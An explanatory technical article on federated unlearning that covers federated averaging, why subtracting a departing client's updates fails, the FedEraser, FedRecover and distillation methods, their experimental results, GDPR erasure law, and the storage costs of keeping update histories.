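# Federated unlearning by stored history and by gradient ascent: storage costs, damage under uneven client data, and missing guarantees

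## Removing one participant from a jointly trained model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not pool. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of one client's data from the shared model without retraining it from scratch. The departing client is called the target client, and the others are the remaining clients.

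Federated unlearning is a young field. In their survey *Federated Unlearning*, Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) counted one paper at the beginning of 2020, and more than 60 per cent of the methods they reviewed date from after 2022.

### Federated averaging

The standard training procedure comes from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named it federated averaging. Suppose there are K clients, client k holds nₖ examples, and n is the total. Write w for the model's parameters and Fₖ(w) for the average loss, or prediction error, of the model on client k's data. Training looks for the w that minimises a weighted sum of the client losses:

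f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

A client with twice as much data therefore counts twice as much. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters wₜ.
2. Each selected client splits its data into small batches. For every batch b it takes a step of gradient descent, w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the loss on the batch and η sets the size of the step. It goes through its whole dataset one or more times in this way.
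3. The client sends back the parameters it has arrived at. The difference between these and wₜ is its client update, Δₖ,ₜ.
4. The server applies the weighted average of the updates:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ,ₜ

When only some clients take part, the sum includes only those clients, and n is their total number of examples. Every client in the next round starts from the new parameters wₜ₊₁.

McMahan and colleagues thought the server should discard each client update after applying it, since they saw no reason to keep it. The averaging step also works without identifying which client sent each update. Both properties help protect privacy but make unlearning harder, because a server that has discarded the updates, or never linked them to clients, has no record of what the target client contributed.

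### Why anyone asks for deletion

A jointly trained model can carry traces of a client's data even though the data never left the client. Romandini and colleagues trained image classifiers for 100 rounds, once with a particular client and once without. On a dataset of bird photographs spread evenly over the clients, the model correctly classified 99.5 per cent of that client's own training images if the client had taken part, and 68 per cent if it had not. Accuracy on new test images was nearly the same (70.7 against 69.4 per cent). The gap on the client's own images is large enough to suggest to an outsider who was in the training data.

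Letting a client leave and continuing to train without it does not reliably remove the effect of its data. In a second experiment, the same group simulated 500 clients, with 4 per cent taking part in each round, and removed one client at round 50. When all clients held similar data, the model was still visibly better on the departed client's data at round 100 than a model that had never been trained on it. The difference disappeared within a few rounds when clients held very different data.

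The legal reason for deletion is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing was based. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, reported in February 2026 that this is one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights. The right belongs to individuals, so if the client is someone's phone, the client and the person with the right are in effect the same. A hospital that leaves a research consortium has no such right, although its patients do, and its reasons for wanting its data removed are more likely to be contractual.

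The server's operator may also want to remove a client. *Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the FedEraser method, mentions several reasons, including data that has been poisoned by an attacker, is out of date, or turns out to be wrong.

How far the law applies to a trained model is unsettled. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) wrote that regulators may order a developer that has processed personal data unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. In judging proportionality, they may consider whether the developer can correct the problem another way, such as by retraining.

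*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, says that people can exercise their rights against a model unless it is anonymous, but that what the developer must do depends partly on cost and feasibility. Technical papers often describe the right to erasure as unconditional, as *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Zhu and Mitra, 2022) does. Under CNIL's guidance, a developer may in principle refuse a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model, because retraining would cost too much. An insurer whose model reveals the details of somebody's claim must in principle offer a remedy. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy and recommends output filters where retraining is disproportionate. It also warns developers that if unlearning techniques improve, they may have to grant requests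 they can now refuse.

Legal scholars also disagree. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, present CNIL's position alongside an argument that Article 17 does support a demand for full retraining, because no method that takes less computation has a proven guarantee. They conclude that developers cannot yet meet many of the regulation's requirements for models by technical means. None of these regulators has endorsed approximate unlearning as sufficient. Shrishak (2025) notes in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* that approximate methods lack strong guarantees. The EDPB commissioned this expert report, but the report does not state the EDPB's official position.

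### Why subtracting the client's updates is not enough

Even if the server kept every update, subtracting the target client's updates from the final model would not be enough to remove that client's influence. A small example shows why.

In a simple example, a model has a single parameter w, which starts at 0, and three clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A's loss is lowest at w = 2, client B's at w = 4 and client C's at w = 12. C is the target client. In each round, every client moves w halfway from its current value to the client's own best value c, which is one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(w − c)² with η = ½.

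| | A's update | B's update | C's update | Model after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, all three clients | +1 | +2 | +6 | 3 |
| Round 2, all three clients | −0.5 | +0.5 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| Round 1, retraining without C | +1 | +2 | none | 1.5 |
| Round 2, retraining without C | +0.25 | +1.25 | none | 2.25 |

Retraining without C gives 2.25. If the server deletes C's updates and averages the stored updates of A and B, it gets 1.5 from the first round and 0 from the second, so the model ends at 1.5, which is too low. If it subtracts only C's share from the final model, it gets 4.5 − (6 + 4.5)/3 = 1, which is also too low.

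Part of the error in the answer 1 arises because subtraction still divides A's and B's updates by three clients instead of two, which accounts for 0.5 in the first round. The other 0.75 arises in the second round, as does all of the error in the answer 1.5. In the first round, all three clients started from the same untouched model, so A and B would have sent the same updates without C. By the second round, C had pulled the model up to 3, above the value that best fits A's data, so A pulled it down. Without C, the model would have been at 1.5, and A would have pulled it up. A's stored second-round update therefore depends on C's data, and deleting C's own updates does not remove that dependence.

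Wu and colleagues put this in general form. For N clients and a final model M, with round t's update from the target client written Δₜ, the model without that client's contributions is

M′ = M − (1/N) Σₜ Δₜ + Σₜ εₜ

The first two terms are the subtraction. The last term, which they call skew, corrects for how every later update would have differed without the participant. The skew grows with the number of rounds that follow, and they knew of no way to calculate it without training again on the original data. Their method does the subtraction, then repairs the damage by training the reduced model to imitate the old model's outputs on unlabelled data.

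The FedEraser paper calls this same dependence "forward coupling", and *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it knowledge permeation. Shrishak points out that a client's data influences every later model even if the client took part only once.

On real models the error can be large. The FedEraser paper includes a baseline that rebuilds the model by adding up the remaining clients' old updates without correcting them. With 20 clients and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this baseline reached a test accuracy of 0.408. FedEraser, which corrects the updates, reached 0.562, within about half a per cent of retraining. On a simpler dataset of shopping records, the baseline reached 0.913 and FedEraser 0.943. These are one group's results on small networks, and the size of the loss evidently depends on the task, but the uncorrected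 model was less accurate on both datasets, which is consistent with the algebra.

### Retraining and the degrees of unlearning

Retraining from scratch with only the remaining clients is the standard against which researchers judge other unlearning methods. It is difficult because the federation would have to repeat every round of communication, and some of the original clients will have gone offline, left, or deleted their data. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, that unlearning requests may keep coming, and each would require another full run.

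Two retraining runs on identical data end in different models because the server selects clients at random and each client shuffles its batches. The strict definitions of unlearning therefore compare probability distributions over models.

Exact unlearning means that the distribution after unlearning is the same as the distribution after retraining. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, state it for whole clients. Let L be the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Then for every set S of possible outcomes,

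P(U(L(all clients), target client) ∈ S) = P(L(remaining clients) ∈ S)

One definition of federated unlearning covers both the final model and the internal records of the server and clients, such as intermediate models and the choice of clients in each round. An algorithm that removes a participant's influence from the final model but leaves it in those records would not meet this definition.

Certified unlearning relaxes the equality by a stated amount. In the usual version, which borrows its form from differential privacy, two small numbers ε and δ bound the difference:

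P(unlearned model ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model ∈ S) + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning of the model, and larger values give a weaker guarantee.

Approximate unlearning offers no such bound. The evidence for it is that the resulting model resembles a retrained one on chosen tests. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026), like much other work, also calls (ε, δ) methods "approximate". The distinction still matters because a proven bound doesn't depend on which tests somebody thought to run. Tao and colleagues judged most of the federated methods before theirs to be heuristics without such a bound.

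### Uneven data and the usual tests

Clients rarely hold similar data. A children's hospital and a cardiac clinic, for example, see different patients. McMahan and colleagues call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when examples are assigned to clients uniformly at random, so that each client's loss Fₖ equals the overall loss f on average. When data is uneven, or non-IID, Fₖ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f.

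Experimenters usually create non-IID data artificially by dividing a labelled dataset among simulated clients. They often draw the clients' shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into shares. A parameter α controls how unequal the shares are. With ten clients, the average share is always 10 per cent, but the standard deviation is about 21 percentage points at α = 0.1, 9 points at α = 1 and under 1 point at α = 100. At α = 0.1, the value Romandini and colleagues used for their uneven federation, one or two clients typically hold most of a class and many hold almost none of it.

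The other way to create uneven client data is to limit each client to a share of the classes, commonly 10, 20 or 50 per cent, which for CIFAR-10 means one, two or five classes. In the 10 per cent split, if the target client is the only one with pictures of ships, removing that client also removes the class, and a retrained model will not recognise ships either. A drop in accuracy from the original model may therefore be correct, and the useful comparison is with the retrained model.

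Three measurements recur in the experiments. Retained accuracy is the share of test examples from the remaining clients' data that the model still classifies correctly after unlearning. For the second measurement, experimenters plant a trigger in the target client's data, such as a small patch of altered pixels with a false label, and the backdoor success rate is how often that trigger still makes the model give the false answer. Membership inference measures how well an attacker can guess from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. Blind guessing scores 50 per cent when members and non-members are equally common. The target for all three is the retrained model's score, though matching it does not prove that the data has gone.

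*FedCARE* (2026) is a typical recent case. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID clients, its method reached 78.52 per cent accuracy after removing a client, against 78.63 per cent for retraining, and a membership inference score of 50.38 per cent in a separate test that removed individual records. The paper leaves out IID results on the grounds that overlapping data makes unlearning look better than it is. This is somewhat at odds with the experiment in which uneven data faded quickly by itself, but data that no other client shares may be both easier to forget and harder to remove without hurting the rest of the model.

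Two families of approximate methods address this problem. The first keeps the update history that McMahan and colleagues intended to discard, and rebuilds the model from the remaining clients' stored updates, correcting for the target client's influence. FedEraser was the first such method. The second family needs no stored history. In the version described in *Federated Unlearning: How to Efficiently Erase a Client in FL?* (Halimi et al., 2022), the target client reverses its training, using gradient ascent to raise the loss on its own data. The remaining clients then train for a few ordinary rounds to restore accuracy.

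## Rebuilding the model from stored client updates

FedEraser repeats a shortened version of the original training without the target client. The server starts again from the initial untrained model and, at each step, combines a stored update from each remaining client with a small amount of new training by that client. The new training corrects for the target client's influence, and clients don't have to repeat all of their original training because the server reuses their old updates.

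### How FedEraser works

The server must store every client's update at regular intervals during the original training, since it cannot know in advance which client will leave. The FedEraser paper calls this interval Δt. If Δt = 2, the server keeps the updates from rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, about half of the total.

When a client leaves, the server works through the stored rounds in order. Write w̃ for the model as rebuilt so far. For each stored round t:

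1. The server sends w̃ to the remaining clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the resulting change, Δ̂ₖ. This is the calibration training.
2. The server combines this change with the client's stored update Δₖ,ₜ:

Δ̃ₖ = ‖Δₖ,ₜ‖ · Δ̂ₖ / ‖Δ̂ₖ‖

3. The server averages the corrected updates Δ̃ₖ, giving more weight to clients with more data.
4. It adds the average to w̃ and moves on to the next stored round.

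Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, so the corrected update has the length of the old update and the direction of the new one. The direction in which the parameters must move to fit the client's data depends on the model's current parameters, and a short training run is enough to estimate it. Because that run stops early, its update is too short, so FedEraser uses the stored length instead. The method assumes that the length would have been about the same without the target client. Round 1 needs no correction, because the target client had not yet influenced the starting model.

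In the earlier three-client example, retraining without C ended at 2.25, and adding up the stored updates of A and B ended at 1.5. FedEraser with Δt = 1 reaches 1.5 after the first round. In the second round, A's stored update is −0.5, but A's best value is 2, so training from 1.5 now moves the model up, and A's corrected update is +0.5. B's update stays at +0.5, and the model ends at 2, closer to the retrained model's 2.25.

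Calibration therefore repairs the direction of A's update and removes two-thirds of the error. The rest comes from the stored lengths of the updates. In retraining, A would have sent +0.25 and B +1.25, and the server has neither number in storage. The FedEraser paper says that the method becomes plain retraining when calibration training is as long as the original local training. The formula does not support this, because the length of each step still comes from storage however long the clients train.

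### An extra divisor in the printed formula

The paper prints the averaging step as

1/((K − 1) Σ pₖ) · Σ pₖ Δ̃ₖ

where both sums run over the K − 1 remaining clients and pₖ is client k's share of their data. These shares already add up to 1. Dividing by Σ pₖ therefore changes nothing, and dividing by K − 1 as well makes every step K − 1 times shorter than the weighted average.

The text describes the result as a weighted average, consistent with standard federated learning, which has no such divisor. The reported results also fit this description better than they fit the formula. With 20 clients and Δt = 2, following the formula literally would mean taking half as many steps as the original training, each a nineteenth of the proper length. A model that changed so little would be unlikely to reach the 98.6 per cent accuracy the paper reports on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.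 In the three-client example, the literal formula gives a final value of 1, which is further from the retrained value than the result of using uncorrected updates.

The intended formula is almost certainly the weighted average. Dividing by K − 1 would be right for an average that counts all clients equally, so the printed formula may mix the two. Anyone implementing the method should check this, particularly because *Empirical Study of Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reprints the formula unchanged.

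### Expected and measured speed-up

Suppose the original training took T rounds, with E passes over the data by each client in every round. Retraining costs each client T × E passes. FedEraser needs only T/Δt rounds, with rE passes in each, where r is the length of calibration training relative to the original local training. The expected speed-up is

TE / ((T/Δt) · rE) = Δt/r

With the paper's main settings, Δt = 2 and r = 0.5, this comes to 4. The measured speed-ups ranged from 3.4 to 4.8:

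| Dataset | Retraining time | FedEraser time | Speed-up | FedEraser test accuracy | Points below retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 169 s | 49.7 s | 3.4 | 0.853 | 0.8 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,080 s | 223 s | 4.8 | 0.986 | 0.5 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 375 s | 92.1 s | 4.1 | 0.943 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,010 s | 751 s | 4.0 | 0.562 | 0.5 |

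These times come from a simulation of all the clients on one workstation, so they include no network delays. Shorter local training doesn't reduce the number of messages, since the server must still send out the model and receive an update from each client in every stored round. Communication falls only by a factor of Δt, which is 2 here. When connections are slow, the overall speed-up should be closer to 2 than to 4.

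### What the FedEraser experiments found

The main experiments used 20 clients and small neural networks. Averaged over the four datasets, FedEraser's test accuracy was 0.61 percentage points below that of retraining. On CIFAR-10, the uncalibrated baseline was 15 points less accurate than FedEraser, but it took only about an eighth of a second because no client had to train. Nearly all of FedEraser's running time therefore goes into calibration.

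The paper tested whether the target client's data had gone by running membership inference attacks and scoring them by F1, which combines precision (how many of the records the attacker names were really in the training data) with recall (how many of the training records the attacker finds). On CIFAR-10, the F1 score fell from 0.951 for the original model to 0.629 for the rebuilt one, slightly below the score for the retrained model. On Adult, it fell from 0.714 to 0.563, against 0.571 for retraining. If half the records are members, calling every record a member scores 0.667, so the attack had become useless by this measure. However, the attack was trained on the original model's outputs, and an attacker who adapted it to the rebuilt model might do better.

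On Adult, the rebuilt model's last-layer weights differed from those of the retrained model by an average angle of 3.99°, compared with 10.56° without calibration. This supports the idea that calibration mainly corrects directions. However, the comparison covers only one layer of a two-layer network, and the paper gives no angle between two separate retraining runs, which would show how much of the 3.99° is ordinary randomness.

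The tests of individual settings are harder to interpret. When Δt was raised from 1 to 10 on Purchase, accuracy rose from 81.3 to 93.7 per cent on the target client's data and from 80.1 to 92.1 per cent on the test data. Retraining reached about 95 per cent on both. The paper suggests that more of the target client's influence survives when the interval is long, but the similar rise on the test data makes it look more as if the model improved in general. It is unclear why storing fewer rounds should produce a better model.

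The timings in this test do not follow the formula either. Under the formula, the time should fall tenfold between Δt = 1 and Δt = 10, but on Adult it fell only from 36.7 to 19.1 seconds. Longer calibration had its clearest effect on Purchase. As r rose from 0.1 to 1, test accuracy increased from 93.9 to 96.2 per cent and accuracy on the target client's data fell by 5.2 points, as would be expected if longer calibration removed more of that client's influence.

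Test accuracy fell as the number of clients grew. On Purchase, it fell from 98.1 per cent with five clients to 96.3 per cent with 25. On CIFAR-10, it was only 32.4 per cent with five clients and fell by 7.2 points as clients were added. In the main experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.2 per cent with 20 clients, so the two experiments must have used different settings, but the paper does not explain the difference.

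None of the experiments tests uneven client data. The paper does not report how the records were divided among the clients, and the experiments do not vary the division. This gap is serious because the rule about lengths depends on how similar the clients are. If all clients hold similar data, their updates shrink together as training converges, so the stored lengths approach zero and the rebuilt model can settle. If their data differs, the updates keep pointing in different directions, and only their average shrinks.

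In the three-client example, the original training settles at 6, where A's update is −2, B's is −1 and C's is +3 in every round. FedEraser would still use steps of length 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rebuilt model would keep jumping between 1.5 and 3.5, while retraining would settle at 3. A network with many parameters may behave better, but we cannot tell from the original experiments.

### FedRecover: estimating what clients would have sent

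FedRecover stores more than FedEraser and contacts the clients less often. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) designed FedRecover to repair a model after the server detects clients sabotaging it, and they point out that a server could treat a departing client the same way. (FedRecovery is a different, later method with a formal guarantee.) In every round of training, the server stores the shared model and each client's update. To rebuild the model, it restarts from the initial model and, in most rounds, calculates what the remaining clients would have sent instead of asking them.

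In FedRecover, an update is the gradient of the client's loss, which the server multiplies by the step size η and subtracts from the model. Let w̄ be the old model in some round, ḡ the gradient the client sent then, and ŵ the recovered model in the same round. The gradient the client would send now is

g = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

The matrix H contains second derivatives of the client's loss, averaged along the straight line from w̄ to ŵ. It describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move. If the server knew H, the formula would be exact.

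In the three-client example, H is 1. A's old gradient in round 2 was 1, at w̄ = 3. The recovered model is at 1.5, so the new gradient is 1 + (1.5 − 3) = −0.5. With η = ½, this gives an update of +0.25, the same update A sends in retraining. The same calculation gives +1.25 for B, and the model ends at 2.25. Here FedRecover gets both the direction and the length right, whereas FedEraser corrected only the direction.

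The losses in the example are parabolas, so H is constant. For a neural network, H changes with the model's parameters and is far too large to store, because a model with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. Cao and colleagues therefore use L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to estimate the product H(ŵ − w̄) from a few earlier rounds. For each of these rounds, it uses the difference between the recovered and old models and the difference between the client's new and old gradients. By default, the server keeps two such pairs for each client.

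The new gradients have to come from the clients, and errors in the estimates build up over time. FedRecover therefore asks the clients for real gradients on four occasions:

- **Warm-up:** all remaining clients compute real gradients in the first 20 rounds, which gives L-BFGS its first data.
- **Periodic correction:** they do so again in every tenth round after that.
- **Abnormality fixing:** if any entry in a client's estimated gradient is larger than a threshold, that client computes the real one. The server sets the threshold from the stored history, so that at most one entry in a million exceeds it in any original round.
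- **Final tuning:** all remaining clients compute real gradients in the last five rounds.

Most of the saving follows from this timetable. In the MNIST experiments, training lasted 2,000 rounds. Warm-up and final tuning took 25 rounds and periodic correction another 197, so clients worked in at least 222 rounds, or 11.1 per cent. This limited the saving to 88.9 per cent, and abnormality fixing reduced it slightly more. The model remained accurate. In one test on MNIST, 40 of 100 clients had planted a backdoor with a success rate of 100 per cent. FedRecover and retraining both reduced this to 1 per cent, with a test error of 7 per cent, and FedRecover saved the clients 88 per cent of the work on average.

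Each correction step improved accuracy in at least one test. In recovery from an attack that only lowers accuracy, the full method had an error of 7 per cent on MNIST. Without periodic correction the error was 37 per cent, and without abnormality fixing it was 26 per cent. Final tuning mattered more on Purchase, where leaving it out raised the error from 13 to 18 per cent.

The 88 per cent figure also depends on how much data clients process per round when retraining. In these comparisons, each retraining client processes only one small batch per round, whereas clients in federated averaging usually process much more data between messages. When Cao and colleagues let retraining clients process more than about 30 batches per round, retraining converged in fewer rounds than FedRecover. At 50 batches, retraining needed 35 per cent less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as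 much computation by the clients.

Unlike the FedEraser experiments, the FedRecover experiments varied how uneven the client data was, on a scale from 0.1 (IID) to 1, with a default of 0.5 for MNIST. FedRecover stayed about as accurate as retraining over a wide range, although both had fairly large errors at 0.9, where the averaging rules work badly. In recovery from the accuracy-lowering attack, FedRecover saved less work as the data became more uneven, because the estimated gradients crossed the abnormality threshold more often and the server had to go back to the clients more often.

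### Why the history alone fails

Cao and colleagues also replayed the remaining clients' stored updates without any correction, and the resulting models' accuracy was close to random guessing. Uncalibrated updates did much better in the FedEraser experiments, where they still gave reasonable accuracy on several datasets.

The three-client example suggests a reason. After the original training settles at 6, A and B keep sending updates of −2 and −1, which cancel C's +3. Without C, each further round of replay moves the model down by 1.5, and it never settles. The damage from replaying old updates should therefore grow with the number of rounds and with how strongly the remaining clients' updates opposed those of the removed clients. Both were probably larger for FedRecover, which replayed 1,000 or 2,000 rounds in which, by default, a fifth of the clients were attacking the model, than for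 FedEraser, which removed one ordinary client out of 20.

### FedRecover's error bound

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the recovered model can be from the retrained one. They assume that each client's loss is smooth and strongly convex: it curves upwards in every direction at a rate of at least μ, like a bowl with a single lowest point. They also assume that no estimated gradient is wrong by more than M. If the step size η is small enough, the recovered model ŵₜ and the retrained model wₜ satisfy

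‖ŵₜ − wₜ‖ ≤ qᵗ ‖ŵ₀ − w₀‖ + ηM (1 − qᵗ)/(1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

Since q is less than 1, the effect of different starting points shrinks toward zero. The remaining distance from the retrained model is at most ηM/(1 − q), or roughly 2M/μ when ημ is small, so it is bounded by a multiple of the error in the estimates.

Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may fail for them. The theorem also takes M as given, so it does not show how accurate the L-BFGS estimates are. Finally, it covers only the version without abnormality fixing, although leaving that step out almost quadrupled the error in the MNIST test.

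Under the theorem, the recovered model converges to the retrained one when M is zero. But the theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, on which gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the same minimum from any starting point. Continuing to train the old model without the target client would also reach that minimum, with no stored history. This assumption therefore removes most of the problem that unlearning is supposed to solve. Even where the bound holds, it limits the distance between the recovered and retrained models' parameters, which is not the same as the (ε, δ) guarantee of certified unlearning.

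Later work has kept the general approach. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduced Crab, which stores information only from selected rounds and clients and rolls the model back instead of replaying the full history.

### Subtraction and distillation

FedEraser and FedRecover both need the remaining clients to take part again. Wu and colleagues doubt that this will work in practice, because phones and other small devices may have deleted their training data by then. Their own method subtracts the removed client's stored updates from the model, then trains the result to imitate the old model, all on the server.

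The imitation step is a form of knowledge distillation, with the old model as the teacher. For each unlabelled example, the server records the probability that the teacher assigns to each class, and trains the reduced model to give the same probabilities. During this training, the server flattens the probabilities so that less likely classes also count. A handwritten 7, for instance, may look a little like a 1 and hardly at all like an 8, and the reduced model can learn this from the teacher. In experiments with five or ten clients, test accuracy developed as follows:

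| Dataset | Original model | After subtraction | After distillation | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% | 52.2% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 10.0% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| Traffic signs | 93.0% | 3.9% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

Subtraction makes these models unusable, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. Distillation then restores nearly all of the accuracy. The backdoor success rate was almost 100 per cent in the original models. After distillation, it was zero on two of the datasets and 6.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 7 per cent after retraining.

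*Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues), a later version of the work, adds that the server needs to keep only the running sum of each client's updates. It also found that subtraction does much less harm to a pretrained language model that the clients have only fine-tuned, with accuracy on film reviews falling from 92.4 to 91.6 per cent. Most of the experiments used IID data, but one test divided MNIST unevenly, and the backdoor success rate stayed below 0.2 per cent after distillation.

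The backdoor results are weaker evidence of forgetting than they appear. A model reduced to guessing will not respond reliably to a trigger, and distillation on clean data can suppress backdoors by itself. Wu and colleagues ran a test with four attackers who used different triggers and labels, and subtracted the updates of only one. The other three backdoors still worked after the subtraction, but distillation reduced their success rates to a low level as well, even though those attackers' updates were still in the model.

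If the target client is an ordinary participant, the reduced model can also relearn some of what was meant to be forgotten, because its teacher is the old model, which was trained on that client's data. A backdoor affects the teacher's outputs only when the trigger appears, so the reduced model does not learn it from ordinary inputs. But the client's data also shaped the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, and the reduced model is trained to copy those. The method therefore looks better suited to removing an attacker's trigger than to honouring a hospital's request to have its patients' data forgotten.

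### What the old updates supply

The stored updates contain useful information about the remaining clients' data. The clearest evidence is a test in which Cao and colleagues kept FedRecover's scheduled rounds of real client work but left out the estimates in between. On MNIST with ordinary averaging, the test error was 52 per cent without the estimates and 5 per cent with them, for almost the same amount of client work. Replaying the history without any client work had left the models performing close to random guessing, so accurate recovery needed both the stored history and the client work.

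Wu and colleagues found something similar for subtraction. When they used the old model to train a randomly initialised model instead of the subtracted one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their largest network was 78.6 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the full method. The subtracted model, though badly damaged, still contained useful information that training on the old model's outputs could not fully replace.

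The stored history does not contain the updates that the remaining clients would have computed on a model the target client never influenced. FedEraser reuses only the length of each stored update and has the remaining clients compute a new direction. FedRecover reuses the whole gradient and adjusts it for the difference between the old and new models. This adjustment becomes less reliable as the models move apart, and correcting it requires the clients' data, which the server does not have.

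Short calibration may not be enough either. When Nguyen and colleagues tested FedEraser on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the rebuilt model's accuracy was 9.9 per cent. The remaining clients had to train it for 30 more ordinary rounds to reach 43.1 per cent, about the same as retraining. These methods reduce the remaining clients' work, but those clients must still be reachable and have kept their data, and the server must have kept the updates for as long as anyone might ask to leave.

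## What storing the history costs

Keeping a history for every client takes up disk space and puts the clients' privacy at risk. A server that uses secure aggregation to protect its clients cannot collect this history.

### The storage formula

A server that keeps each client's update separately needs

storage = clients per round × stored rounds × parameters × bytes per parameter

The network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters. At 4 bytes per parameter, one update takes 6.65 MB. If 100 clients take part in each of 2,000 rounds, the server receives 200,000 updates, which together take 1.33 TB. The table shows how the total changes with model size and what the server keeps.

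| What the server keeps | Size of each item | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, all updates | 6.65 MB | 1.33 TB |
| Small network, updates from every second round (Δt = 2) | 6.65 MB | 0.67 TB |
| Small network, shared models only | 6.65 MB | 13.3 GB |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters, all updates | 16 GB | 3,200 TB |
| Adapters with 40 million parameters, all updates | 80 MB | 16 TB |

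The last two rows assume 2 bytes per parameter. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that clients train while the rest of the model stays fixed. The totals are all illustrative, and a real federation might fine-tune a language model with far fewer clients and rounds. With 10 clients and 100 rounds, the full updates would take 16 TB and the adapters 80 GB.

Storing only the shared model from each round takes little space, but it doesn't separately record what each client contributed. The server could use these models to return to a round before the target client joined, but this doesn't help if the client took part from the start. Some methods with formal guarantees rely on such checkpoints.

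*Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), which deals with models that rank search results, gives the storage needed for one client as the number of stored rounds times the size of an update. It writes this size as the update's L2 norm, which is the vector's magnitude and doesn't determine how much memory the vector takes. The size should be the number of parameters.

Cao and colleagues give FedRecover's storage as O(nMT) for n clients, M parameters and T rounds. In their example, a million clients train ResNet-20, a very small image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. Each client takes part in 100 rounds on average, and the history takes up about 100 TB. Their experiments needed at most 200 GB. They note that the history can be kept on hard disks instead of in main memory, and they consider this amount of storage acceptable for a modern data centre.

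The storage cost seems reasonable for small models. Ten hospitals that trained the digit network for 500 rounds would need only 33 GB. Disk space becomes a serious obstacle when there are very many clients, when the model is large, or, according to *FedCARE*, when training runs for a long time.

FedRecover's estimates also require more computation on the server. Cao and colleagues say each estimate takes O(M²s) operations, where s is the number of earlier rounds that L-BFGS uses. For the digit network with s = 2, that would be about 5.5 trillion operations. This figure is probably too high, because the usual L-BFGS calculation takes a number of steps proportional to Ms.

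### Storing fewer rounds

The simplest way to save space is to increase Δt, the interval between stored rounds, which also shortens unlearning.

The possible price is weaker forgetting, which is how *Federated Unlearning* explains the higher accuracy on the target client's data at longer intervals.

The gap between the two accuracies is a better guide, because a general improvement in the model would raise test accuracy as well. The gap widened on all three datasets as Δt rose from 1 to 10, by about 0.4 percentage points on the shopping records, 0.8 on the census records and 1.1 on the handwritten digits. This supports the paper's explanation, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margin of error.

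*Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies FedEraser to devices that share a radio channel. If training takes I rounds and the server stores one in every Δi, it keeps J = ⌊I/Δi⌋ rounds. The analysis also treats J as the number of rounds that the remaining clients need to reach a chosen accuracy. This limits how long the interval Δi can be, because a server with too few stored rounds would run out before the rebuilt model was accurate enough.

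The simulations never vary the interval, so they do not show the drawbacks of a longer one. They suggest that the history may save less time than FedEraser's formula implies. Unlearning finished only 9 to 11 per cent sooner than retraining, and part of this gain came from dividing the bandwidth better among devices. When all devices had equal bandwidth, the gain in one test was about 7 per cent.

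### Choosing which updates to keep

A server can also try to keep only the most useful updates. FedADP, from *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation* (Jiang, Tong and colleagues, 2024), keeps the 60 per cent of rounds in which the shared model changed direction most. From each of these rounds, it keeps the 70 per cent of client updates closest in direction to the average update. This leaves 42 per cent of the history, or 0.56 TB in the digit network example.

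In an MNIST experiment with 20 clients, the model reached about 88 per cent accuracy with these settings. Accuracy fell to about 82 per cent when the server kept only half of the updates from each selected round, and keeping more than 70 per cent brought little benefit. The server needs extra space during training because it holds all recent updates until the loss has fallen by 10 per cent, then decides which to keep.

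Choosing updates this way could be unfair to clients with unusual data. Their updates tend to point away from the average, so the server is more likely to discard them. In FedADP, only the clients whose updates the server kept then help rebuild the model, so the rebuilt model may be worse for the others.

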